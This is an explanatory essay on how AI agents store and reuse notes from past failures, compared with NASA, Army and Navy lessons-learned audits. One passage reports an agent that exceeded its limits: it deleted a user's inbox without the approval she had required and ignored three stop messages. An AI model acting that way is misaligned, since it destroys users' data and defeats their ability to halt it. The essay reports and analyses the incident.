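# Whether accumulated failure notes make deployed AI agents safer or more brittle

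## How AI agents come to carry notes from past failures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. Software around the model, called a harness, runs the commands in the model's text and returns the results, and the model then produces its next step. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the basic design of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which search code, run tests and edit files with little supervision. Other agents sort email or manage a calendar. An agent is deployed once people use it for real work, so its mistakes affect their files and inboxes.

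Many deployed agents carry failure notes, which are written instructions or lessons kept because something went wrong, in the hope of changing later behaviour. Either a person or the agent may write them. Space agencies, armies and companies have long kept such notes in lessons-learned databases, which failed largely because people did not consult them. An agent's software, by contrast, may give the model the notes on every task, including tasks they do not fit.

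### Why an agent needs written notes

A language model's next action depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is the text the model receives as input before each action, including standing instructions, the user's request, files it has opened, and the output of commands it has run. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that every session "begins with a fresh context window." An agent that wrecked a database on Monday therefore starts a new session on Tuesday with no record of the event, unless the new context includes text about it.

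*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to keep notes rather than retrain a model's weights. Retraining takes a lot of computation, can damage the model's general abilities, and is impossible for outsiders when a company keeps the weights private. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can read text, developers can change it while a system is running, and one model's notes can be given to another. All this makes failure notes very easy to add. One new line in a text file can affect every later session, and nobody is required to test it first.

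Context also has a size limit, called the context window. When a long task fills the window, many harnesses compress the older text into a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may omit an instruction that a user typed into the chat an hour earlier.

### A deleted inbox and the rule that followed

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. She told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction and began trashing mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and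 "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while the commands kept running. She stopped it by running to the computer. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake."

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait. According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said yes, admitted it had violated the instruction, and said it had now written the incident into its memory as a hard rule to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the rule went into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The agent's "yes" is poor evidence about what caused the violation, because Yue's question had put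 the instruction back in the context, whatever the summary had dropped.

That rule is a failure note, and any such note has to travel the same five steps before it does any good:

1. An incident happens. Here the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval.
2. Someone writes a lesson from it. Here the agent produced the wording itself.
3. The lesson goes into storage outside the conversation, in this case MEMORY.md.
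4. In a later session, the harness delivers the lesson into the model's context.
5. With the lesson in context, the model acts differently. It lists the emails it would delete, and waits.

The published accounts of Yue's case cover the first three steps. None reports whether the rule reached a later session or changed the agent's behavior.

The rule largely repeated Yue's earlier instruction to wait for approval. Only its location changed, so if the note helps, it helps by surviving compaction and reappearing in later sessions. The reported wording covers approval before an action but not what to do when the user says stop, though the agent had kept going through three such messages.

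### Where the notes live

The first place failure notes are stored is the instruction file, a text file usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the harness loads into a coding agent's context. People edit it, often as a team, and keep it alongside the project's code. It also holds build commands and coding conventions. Anthropic lists occasions for adding to the file, starting with "Claude makes the same mistake a second time." One of its training courses makes this a rule that the correction goes into CLAUDE.md after a mistake has occurred twice. OpenAI gives Codex users almost the same advice, but tells them to ask the agent for a retrospective before updating AGENTS.md. The agent then helps draft the lesson, and a person can still decide whether to keep it.

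Anthropic's course includes a sample file for an insurer's customer portal, with a section headed "Things Claude gets wrong." One entry forbids logging request and response bodies because they can hold personal data. Another forbids changing the versions of the software packages the project depends on because a different team owns them. A note's provenance is the record of where it came from, including the incident, date, evidence and reason. These two entries give only a brief reason, so someone who inherits them would have nothing else to go on when deciding whether the danger still exists.

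Notes in an instruction file reach the agent almost automatically. Claude Code loads the project's main CLAUDE.md in full at the start of each session and rereads it from disk after compaction, whereas an instruction typed into a chat is not reloaded this way. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because it says longer files reduce adherence, but adding a line for every repeated mistake makes the file longer. Loading the notes also does not guarantee that the model will follow them. Anthropic describes the file as context that the model tries to follow, and directs users who must block an action to software checks that apply whatever the model decides.

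Memory files are the second place, and the agent writes these itself. Claude Code's auto memory is on by default in local sessions and sorts notes into four kinds, one of which holds the user's corrections. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, also named MEMORY.md, load at the start of every session. Longer notes sit in separate files that enter the context only when the model opens them. Much like a report in a human archive, a failure note in one of those files goes unread unless something prompts a reader to look for it.

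Anthropic also sells a hosted service, Managed Agents, in which several agents can share one memory store. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from, and a way to roll back to an earlier version. The announcement also includes a report from the retailer Rakuten of 97% fewer first-pass errors, but it doesn't explain how Rakuten counted them, so the figure is only a testimonial.

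Agents that write notes as they work tend to accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. To address this, Anthropic introduced a process it calls dreaming at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a Claude model reads an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it found in the transcripts. The original store is unchanged, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes an option to apply the updates without review, and lists recurring mistakes among the patterns that a single agent could not find alone.

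Dreaming is still a research preview. Developers can steer it with written guidance, and the example in the documentation has the model ignore "one-off debugging notes." That makes sense for small bugs, but it would be a bad filter for failures in general, because a rare and severe failure such as Yue's is likely to appear in the transcripts only once.

The third place is the learned playbook, a set of lessons that an agent system writes and updates from its own runs. Four research systems established the idea:

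- In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model write a short reflection after each failed attempt and keep the last few for its next try at the same task.
- In ExpeL, Zhao and colleagues carried lessons from one task to others, with a model adding, editing, upvoting and downvoting entries in a shared list and the system deleting any entry whose score reached zero.
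- In ReasoningBank, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had a model judge the agent's runs as successes or failures without an answer key, draw lessons from both, and fetch the most relevant ones for each new task.
- In ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, Zhang and colleagues kept the playbook as separate bullet points, each with a count of how often it had helped or misled, and split the work of doing the task, drawing the lesson and editing the list.

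The step from Reflexion to ExpeL matters most for brittleness. Reflexion uses a note only on the task that produced it, so the note has little chance to cause harm elsewhere. From ExpeL onwards, a lesson from one task shapes behaviour on others, so its effect depends on its scope, the conditions under which it is meant to apply. Zhao and colleagues sought wide scope by instructing the model to write generally applicable rules without mentioning the trials behind them.

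Playbooks have since moved into products. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM ships in its CUGA agent and watsonx Orchestrate platform. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons from the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's actions and observations during that task. A later stage merges near-duplicate lessons into guidelines. In one test, 147 trajectories produced 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. The same model ran the agent and wrote and merged the lessons, with no human labelling.

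### What "safer" and "more brittle" mean

Failure notes make an agent safer if known harms recur less often and the notes add no new harms. They make it more brittle if it does worse on cases other than the ones that prompted them. One note can do both. An agent following a note to always show its plan and wait for approval would have spared Yue's inbox. But if its user had approved a cleanup job in advance and scheduled it for the night, the same agent would wait until morning without doing the work. The second situation is a boundary case, meaning one that resembles the case behind the note but in which following the note is wrong.

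Jayaram and colleagues document a real boundary case. Many online services return long lists one page at a time, and the IBM system had learned from many separate runs to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. On one task, the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the service's default was 5. The first page held 5 items, so the agent took it for the last and missed the rest. This was a regression, meaning a failure on a task that the agent had passed without the notes. The team fixed it by hand, rewording the guideline so that the agent sets the page limit itself and continues until it gets an empty page.

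Most experiments on failure notes measure task success, which is narrower than safety. Ouyang et al. report the share of tasks completed and the number of steps taken. Zhang et al. and Jayaram et al. report completion rates on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In a completion rate, a wrong answer and a wiped mailbox each count as one failure, so a higher rate doesn't show whether serious harms became rarer.

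Averages can hide brittleness. If a note fixes ten tasks and breaks four, the results show only a gain of six. Counting the broken tasks separately is better, but it requires repeated runs, because a task that fails just after a new note is added may have failed by chance. When Jayaram and colleagues ran identical configurations more than once, about 32 of 168 tasks changed outcome, while the total barely moved.

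Teams that follow the vendors' advice face a similar gap, because the suggested measures don't count the tasks that a new rule made worse. Anthropic's course suggests tracking how often Claude repeats a mistake that CLAUDE.md should have prevented, which is a fair measure of whether known failures recur. It also suggests tracking how long a new team member takes to get a first code change accepted.

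## What audits of NASA's lessons-learned system found

Between 2001 and 2012, auditors and accident investigators three times examined NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, an archive of lessons from the agency's projects. A lessons-learned system is an organization's process and database for collecting, checking, storing and spreading lessons. NASA's system began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, gives 1995 as the starting year. The archive held more than 900 lessons by the time of the GAO audit.

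NASA defines a lesson as knowledge or understanding gained by experience, good or bad. A lesson must have a real or assumed effect on operations, be factually correct, and identify a specific design, process or decision that makes failure less likely or reinforces a good result.

### Four steps from incident to reader

GAO described a lessons-learned process as four steps and looked at how NASA handled them:

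- **Collection.** Staff gather lessons from accident reports, project critiques and meetings. NASA's rules told managers to submit any significant lesson promptly.
- **Verification.** Experts check that a lesson is correct and decide whether it applies to one department, many projects or the whole organization. At NASA the field centers usually did the first review and a headquarters safety office did the last.
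- **Storage.** The lesson goes into a database that people can search. NASA kept every entry indefinitely and never went back to check whether it was still current or relevant.
- **Dissemination.** The lesson reaches people who can use it. An organization can "push" lessons to users automatically, or leave users to "pull" them out by searching. NASA's system relied on pull.

GAO called dissemination the most important step, since a lesson does little good unless someone receives and uses it. An agent's instruction file delivers lessons without the agent having to search for them, but delivery does not guarantee that behaviour changes. NASA had no data on whether it did, because the safety office counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson.

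### What managers told GAO in 2001

GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) reports the results of an online questionnaire for all 192 of NASA's program and project managers. GAO received 115 usable answers, a response rate of 60%. Of these managers, 27% had not heard of the system before the survey, although NASA's rules directed them to consult it before major milestones. The survey also covered use of the system over the previous two years:

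| Times in the past two years | Looked for lessons | Submitted a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 17% | 12% |
| 3–5 | 16% | 6% |
| 6–9 | 7% | 2% |
| 10 or more | 5% | 3% |
| Did not know | 29% | 30% |
| No answer | 4% | 4% |

The left-hand column is less bleak than GAO's summary that projects seldom used the system. At least 45% reported looking for lessons in it, but only 17.5% of respondents, about 20 people, had ever applied a lesson they found there. Quite a few managers must have searched without finding anything they could use.

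Most respondents (58%) also said NASA's processes and systems did not let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. One manager complained to GAO of having to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons" to reach a few "jewels." Entries ranged from program management to the technical causes of failures, so a search could return a lot of material from unrelated work. One official said reviewing the whole database for a project took about two weeks.

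So the usual explanation for why such archives fail, that nobody reads them, covers only part of what GAO found. Relevance was a separate problem. Push delivery removes the need to search, for a manager or an agent, but not the need to work out which lessons apply. One NASA manager saw this coming when asked how to improve the system. The manager wanted notifications aimed at the projects likely to benefit, not sent to everyone, because "too much data inhibits information." (How many notes to show an agent, and when, is a question for a later section.)

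Managers also said they had no time to write lessons, and some feared that admitting a mistake would mark them as poor project managers. One told GAO that people are "never rewarded" for describing how they caused a problem. Most managers learned from engineering reviews, project briefings and talks with colleagues instead. This worked well enough inside a program, but they knew much less about lessons from other centers.

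The survey is limited because it recorded what managers remembered and believed, and 40% of them did not complete it. GAO thought non-response had not distorted the results much, because the respondents were spread across NASA's areas of work in about the same proportions as managers overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether managers who ignored the questionnaire also ignored the database.

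### Mars Observer and Mars Polar Lander

Congress asked for the audit after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in late 1999. One of them, Mars Polar Lander, became GAO's main example of NASA failing to heed a lesson, in this case one from the Mars Observer spacecraft.

In August 1993, about three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, Mars Observer had to pressurize its propulsion system by opening valves with small explosive charges. The shock might damage radio electronics while they were running, so the mission team had the transmitter switched off for the operation, according to The Space Review, and never heard from the spacecraft again.

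An independent board had no data from the critical minutes, so it had to work through 60 failure scenarios, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995), the leading theory was that the spacecraft began to spin rapidly and entered an emergency mode. This interrupted its stored commands, so the transmitter never came back on. The board kept three other possible causes on its list, and a second board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) added two more.

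One lesson was to maintain telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends about its condition, during critical events. Mars Polar Lander's designers did not do this. As planned, the lander stopped transmitting before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999. It was due to resume contact from the surface but never did.

GAO writes that the lander's designers did not heed the telemetry lesson from Mars Observer, but it does not say whether NASA's database contained that lesson. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the designers overlooked a database entry. NASA did file lessons from the accident. One entry, *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994), covers a different lesson, advising engineers to ensure that automatic fault responses work properly in any spacecraft state and don't interrupt critical activities.

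The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives a tight budget as another explanation. The project had to reach the surface for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander that was already cheap, so its managers spent nothing on work that did not directly contribute to a safe landing. They left out telemetry because it does not help a spacecraft land, and senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed. The board called this "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one," because it saved one project money but the loss of information put later Mars landers at risk.

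If the board is right about the reason, a better search engine would not have changed the decision, because someone would still have had to put the lesson ahead of a conflicting budget rule. An agent can face a similar conflict when a user wants a job done quickly and a failure note recommends a slower step.

The JPL Special Review Board traced the probable cause of the crash to the software that shut down the descent engines, not to the missing telemetry. The software used a signal from sensors in the legs to detect contact with the ground and cut the engines. But the legs unfolding during the descent probably produced a brief false signal, which the software accepted as a touchdown. Once the radar switched off, at a height of about 40 metres, the software could act on that signal. The lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel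 Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reports that one extra line of code would have fixed the problem.

The JPL Special Review Board had "little doubt" about the cause of the failure, but without the omitted telemetry it could not rule out others. Its top recommendation for the next lander was to add telemetry during entry, descent and landing, a lesson NASA had already learned from an earlier failure.

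The board's report also describes a less familiar episode that is more informative about warnings, because a specific warning reached the right people in time and still failed. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to examine how Mars Polar Lander might fail. Before the landing, they identified a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the description left the experts with no concerns. The warning failed because they accepted a description that did not match the software, which did not behave as intended. Nobody had tested the touchdown function with the lander in its flight configuration.

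### The Columbia board's remarks

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) discusses several databases meant to help shuttle managers judge risk, including the lessons-learned system.

The board found the lessons-learned system much simpler to use than the shuttle program's database of technical problems, but people familiar with the system said that design engineers and safety staff used it "only on an ad hoc basis." In a formal finding, the board added that senior safety managers and the managers of the shuttle's main elements did not use the system when making decisions. These remarks agree with GAO's survey but are not entirely independent of it, because the board cites that survey in support.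 Neither remark connects the accident to a particular unread lesson.

The problem database had a more serious fault. Staff entered a foam strike only if managers had formally declared it an in-flight anomaly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this practice hid the full extent of the trend. Even a diligent reader would have undercounted the strikes, because some were never entered.

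The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, thought attitudes were part of the problem. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes him as saying that NASA felt bringing up past failures somehow tarnished its employees. Managers had told GAO much the same thing two years earlier.

### The 2012 audit

NASA tried to improve the system. In 2005 it launched the NASA Engineering Network, a website that could search several of the agency's collections at once, and Nextgov's *NASA's new mission* (2006) describes a lessons portal with recommendations for future action. But NASA also loosened its rules. Under its 2002 and 2005 policies, managers were supposed to contribute lessons throughout a project. The 2007 policy required them to contribute only at the end, and no longer explicitly required them to use the database. The NASA Office of Inspector General pointed out that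 a project may have changed managers several times before it ends, so lessons from its early years are easily lost.

The Inspector General's office surveyed the 32 managers of science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and 28 responded. Sixteen had used the system. Six of them described it as useful, and the other ten said it had not contributed to their project's success or helped them manage the project. One manager had found nothing useful but was "able to say that we had checked this box." Twelve of the 28 had contributed to the system.

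That last answer shows that a manager can comply with a requirement to consult an archive and gain nothing from it. Several other managers said their projects were unique, or that the lessons came from projects too different from their own. That may have been true or just an excuse. We can't tell from the survey, because the auditors did not compare the database with the problems each project later had.

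Contributions were very uneven. From 2005 to 2010, JPL was the only center to add lessons consistently, at nearly 12 a year. The annual total jumped to 94 in 2010, but 78 of those lessons came from Kennedy Space Center and concerned the Space Shuttle program.

Funding did not explain the differences. Over fiscal years 2008 to 2010, JPL received $70,000 for lessons-learned work and contributed 35 lessons, while Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Glenn's money also paid for knowledge-sharing across the agency, according to a NASA manager cited in a footnote to the NASA Office of Inspector General's report, so it is unfair to compare Glenn's cost of about $94,000 a lesson with JPL's $2,000.

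Glenn and JPL were the only two of NASA's ten centers that fully complied with the agency's lessons-learned procedures, yet one produced a steady supply of lessons and the other hardly any. An auditor who checked only for committees and procedures would have rated them the same.

The NASA Office of Inspector General also found that six of the ten centers did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards. Engineers have to work from standards, so a lesson built into a standard can reach someone who never opens the database. The cross-reference also lets a later engineer look up the incident behind a rule.

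The system cost $782,000 in fiscal 2011, and NASA's Office of Inspector General questioned whether this was a prudent investment. GAO had put the annual operating cost at $50,000 to $100,000 in 2002, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later one includes lessons-learned work at the centers. NASA's Chief Engineer conceded that the system had not received the attention it needed to work as designed, and agreed to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer to draw up a strategy. The Chief Engineer still considered the system a worthwhile investment, citing monthly usage figures, but acknowledged that its benefits were hard to quantify. The Inspector General's office remained sceptical and kept its recommendation to reconsider the system open. This account describes the system as of early 2012.

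### Use is not the same as prevention

Neither the Chief Engineer nor the auditors had the data to settle their disagreement. GAO had recommended ten years earlier that NASA track the effectiveness of its lessons with objective measures, but in 2012 NASA had only usage data. The audits measured awareness, searches, submissions, procedures and spending, along with managers' opinions of the results. They did not trace whether reading a lesson helped anyone prevent a failure. Although low use is good evidence that an archive is not working, high use would not have shown that it was preventing accidents.

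Evidence that a lesson prevented a failure would have to link the lesson to a changed decision and show what happened when the same danger returned. *Lessons from mistakes* describes a case that comes close. The computer on the Clementine spacecraft froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. A "watchdog" program should have stopped the thruster, but it could not run on the frozen computer. The spacecraft used up its fuel, and the mission was lost. Engineers on a later mission, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR), learned from this and built the watchdog into the hardware. NEAR's computer then crashed in a similar way. Its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the watchdog cut off each firing at once, and the spacecraft survived.

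One success cannot show how often lessons work, and people who write about lessons tend to remember the good ones. But this lesson worked because the engineers had built it into the spacecraft before NEAR's computer crashed, so nobody had to search for it, remember it or decide whether it applied.

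## What evaluations of military and corporate systems found

NASA's managers often did not consult their archive of lessons. The US Army's lessons did reach the people who were supposed to act on them, but units kept making the same mistakes.

### Two plans to reduce friendly fire

GAO's *Army Training* (1993) examined how the Army used lessons from its combat training centers, where units practise against an opposing force while observers and electronic instruments record their performance. The Center for Army Lessons Learned studied these records for trends and published bulletins. The bulletins went to 18 specialist schools, such as the infantry, armor and engineering schools, which could change how soldiers train.

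The schools made some use of the bulletins, but the Army's training command did not rank the lessons by importance, so each school's staff chose which ones to address. Neither the command nor the schools tracked which lessons had changed the training, or whether the changes worked. GAO had made a similar complaint in 1986, when the Center was still being planned: the same problems kept appearing in the Army's assessments of its exercises, and the Army had no system for finding the causes.

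Friendly fire is the best-documented example. In August 1988 a tank on a firing range in Germany shot outside its permitted area, hit two infantry vehicles and caused several casualties. The head of the training command ordered a study, which found that units at the National Training Center in California were "destroying" their own side's tanks with the lasers that simulate live weapons. In February 1989 the Army issued a plan with fixes in six areas, including navigation and target identification, and assigned each action to an organization. Those organizations either did nothing or kept no record of what they did. The Center was still finding friendly-fire problems in 1990.

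In December 1990, weeks before the Gulf War, the Army issued a second plan that covered the same six areas as the first and two more. This time it followed through more aggressively, and by 1993 GAO saw improvement. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) reports that friendly-fire incidents at the National Training Center had fallen by more than 50% since 1990.

The two plans had so much in common that follow-through probably mattered more than the quality of the lesson. The war is a rival explanation, though, because it gave every commander a reason to worry about friendly fire. GAO's 1995 report also credits a plan that was based on incidents from 1990 to 1993 and so came too late to explain the early part of the decline. The report gives a percentage without the number of incidents.

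Army officials told GAO in 1993 that the recurring problems were less severe than before, and that some would never disappear because the Army is always training new soldiers. This objection is fair, since training centers exist to let people make mistakes, and new soldiers would make many of the same ones even if the Army taught every lesson well. GAO answered that the Army could not know how well it was doing without tracking what happened to each lesson.

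Staff turnover made this worse. In April 1988 the training command approved a list of 28 priority problems but never acted on it. By the time GAO asked why, everyone involved had left and there were no records. Officials at the Engineer School needed several days to find a copy of the plan for fixing their own units' problems.

### What the services left out and what they checked

The 1995 review covered all four services and the Joint Staff, which coordinates them. GAO asked whether each one collected its important lessons, looked for trends, tracked its fixes and tested whether they worked.

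| | Gaps in the database | Looked for trends | Tracked fixes | Tested fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | None reported | Yes | Planned for training and doctrine | Planned |
| Marine Corps | About half of required after-action reports, plus training center reports | No | Yes | Required |
| Navy | Debriefings aboard ships, and repeats of known problems | No | Process set up but not yet used | Not required |
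| Air Force | Reports from many units | No | Varied by command | Required, but in place at only two of four commands |
| Joint Staff | None reported | No | Yes | Seldom |

Some of the missing material concerned serious problems. Marine Corps training reports described artillery fire landing on or behind friendly forces, but the lessons database did not routinely include those reports. One Air Force wing kept its own database, which included a lesson about radar systems that identified friendly aircraft as hostile. The wing did not know that its parent command had a lessons program. The Joint Staff avoided such gaps by comparing the reports it received with the exercise schedule to see which were missing.

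The Navy rejected any lesson that resembled one already in its database, so the database could not show how often a problem recurred. An agent's memory can lose the same information when software merges duplicate notes without keeping a count of the incidents behind them.

Even well-distributed lessons got little use. The Navy sent its database to more than 1,000 commands, units and ships, but some fleet staff said they seldom used it because they were busy and it held over 4,000 reports in no order of priority. One Air Force command also had more than 4,000 lessons and received about one request a week in 1994. GAO thought the main obstacle was that people had no training in using the databases. Many users said so, but some Atlantic Fleet officers said they didn't need the database because they already learned from newsletters and from colleagues on other ships.

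The services knew about their problems. According to an Air Force report on the 1992–93 operation in Somalia, almost every problem that occurred there had already been documented in earlier exercises and operations, and "we end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." Joint Staff officials told GAO that poor training on their transport planning system had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

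### A fix that existed on paper

GAO marked both of its 1993 recommendations to the Army as implemented, citing a new Remedial Action Program that was supposed to rank problems, assign them to someone and track what happened. GAO's documents give different start dates for the program. The recommendation page lists April 1994, the 1995 review gives an expected start of September 1995, and *Military Readiness* (1999) gives October 1996.

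The 1999 report found that the program had "not been very successful." The program lacked complete data on recurring problems and had no way to enforce changes. A 1998 review by the Center for Army Lessons Learned listed mistakes that units at the National Training Center had repeated in every quarter since 1994. One was keeping incomplete minefield records, which led to more friendly-fire incidents.

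GAO also surveyed the commanders of all 123 active-duty battalions that trained at the centers in fiscal 1998, and 96 replied. Of these, 83% said the exercises were very useful for improving their unit's proficiency. They gave lower ratings to the written "take-home package" that recorded a unit's strengths and weaknesses. Thirty percent called it marginally useful or not useful, and another 35% called it only somewhat useful. Some commanders complained that the packages used generic language, and one package arrived three months late.

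By then many of the people who had made the mistakes were gone. Within 90 days of the exercise, 57% of the battalions had lost their operations officer and 56% their intelligence officer. Three-quarters of the commanders said they had been unable to work on all the weaknesses the exercise had exposed, which also limited how much a better-written package could have helped.

### Ship fires and the joint system

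The services later adopted a shared database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS). In 2015, GAO's *Operational Contract Support* examined its lessons on the use of contractors in military operations. Apart from the Army, the services were generally not collecting these lessons. JLLIS also had no label to search for them by and no set place to look for them. The Defense Department later added both, which made the lessons easier to find, but GAO's follow-up does not show whether anyone then used them.

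GAO's *Navy Ship Fires* (2023) covers fires on ships under repair, which burn easily because welders work in cramped spaces near flammable material, often with the fire-suppression systems disconnected. After a 2012 fire led the Navy to scrap the submarine USS Miami, it wrote a fire-safety manual for ships in maintenance. Nine more major fires had occurred by the end of 2022. One of them, in July 2020, burned for days and did over $3 billion of damage to the USS Bonhomme Richard, which the Navy also scrapped.

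The Navy reviewed 15 major fires after that loss and concluded that it had been losing lessons over time. GAO found few lessons from these fires in the JLLIS database. Investigation reports often contained personal or legally protected information, and the command that ran the database was not authorized to remove it. People shared other lessons by email, in meetings or through a separate submarine-force website.

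Many incidents never became lessons because they were not entered in the reporting system. The Navy requires staff to report even small fires, but its safety command found that about 92% of the fires in port in 2017 and 2018 were missing from the official system. Some workers did not know what to report, and the culture did not encourage reporting. The Navy has since replaced the system, but maintenance officials told GAO that a single report could take two to four hours to enter. An agent can write a note in seconds, but it still has to recognise that something went wrong.

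Navy officials also said they did not share lessons widely because some might apply to only one ship. Some lessons are that narrow, but a single fire can produce both narrow and broad ones. On one submarine, an uncovered hole in the deck and low water pressure hampered the firefighters, and the crew did not set up barriers against smoke. The hole was a fault in that submarine, but training crews to use smoke curtains could help on many others.

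The Navy changed its guidance in January 2024, telling commands to redact useful investigation reports and upload them to JLLIS, and GAO closed that recommendation. The harder problem is getting people to follow lessons already in the rules. In December 2024, the Naval Safety Command reported finding more than 500 failures to comply with fire-safety policies on ships and in shipyards during 34 local assessments.

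Acting on some known lessons also takes money. The Navy's review found that 11 of the 15 major fires had happened outside normal business hours. GAO later found that a hiring freeze had made fire-safety posts hard to fill, and that budget requests for the next two years did not cover the staff needed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Navy needs to improve fire safety enforcement on ships, watchdog warns* (2025).

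### Lessons from buying AI

Federal agencies have recently made the same omission with AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common any particular problem is.

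Two agencies did not record what they learned from problems with AI tools. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool called SoKAT in January 2023 because the improvement it offered was too small to justify its cost. Officials wrote down no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage from images struggled to distinguish types of dwellings. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. The agency then kept the vendor for another year, so staff elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing about this weakness.

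All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, and GAO lists its recommendations to them as open. Writing these lessons down is clearly worthwhile, but given the Army's experience, a policy that only requires people to submit them is unlikely to be enough.

### What companies did differently

In its 2002 audit of NASA, GAO also looked at organizations known for sharing knowledge well. One of them, Ford, kept a database of good manufacturing practices, and company experts checked the entries for accuracy. Each plant had someone, usually a production engineer, who received new entries when they opened the system and added the plant's own. Engineers from different plants also met every quarter to discuss how they had used the practices.

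Ford's managers had a reason to consult the database, because each plant had to raise productivity by 5% a year and the database offered ways to do it. The company also rewarded employees whose lessons it adopted, and judged managers partly on how well they shared knowledge. NASA's managers, by contrast, had to consult their archive but often had no immediate problem it would solve.

GAO found similar arrangements at other organizations. The World Bank spent about 3% of its administrative budget on managing knowledge and had about 120 groups in which staff with a common interest, such as urban services, shared their experience. The Department of Energy automatically emailed important lessons to users. An aerospace company taught its executives to file after-action reports because it thought employees would take lessons seriously if managers used them.

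These ideas are sensible, but GAO's evidence for them is weak. GAO picked organizations already known for this work and did not compare them with similar ones that had tried the same methods and failed. Part of its account of Ford comes from business books and the company's annual report. GAO did not measure how much of any plant's improvement came from the database. Ford's entries were mostly ways to work more efficiently, so they provide little evidence about preventing accidents.

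*Different Knowledge, Different Benefits* (2007), an independent study by Haas and Hansen, examined 182 sales teams at a management consulting firm. Teams that used documents from colleagues saved time but did not produce better work, while personal advice from colleagues improved the work but saved no time. The study covered only one firm and the documents were not failure notes, but the results suggest that a written record is not a substitute for talking to the person who wrote it.

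### Evidence that reviewing failure helps

There is much better evidence for debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which people discuss a task they have just done and work out how to do it better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. They measured the benefit with a statistic called *d*:

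*d* = (average score with a debrief − average score without one) ÷ standard deviation

On average, participants who had a debrief scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than those who did not (*d* = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical participant who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who did not. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulations and real settings.

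*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average *d* of 0.79. The two analyses cover some of the same research, so the second is not fully independent confirmation. Still, these are large effects on general performance, though not on serious accidents, for something that takes as little effort as a conversation.

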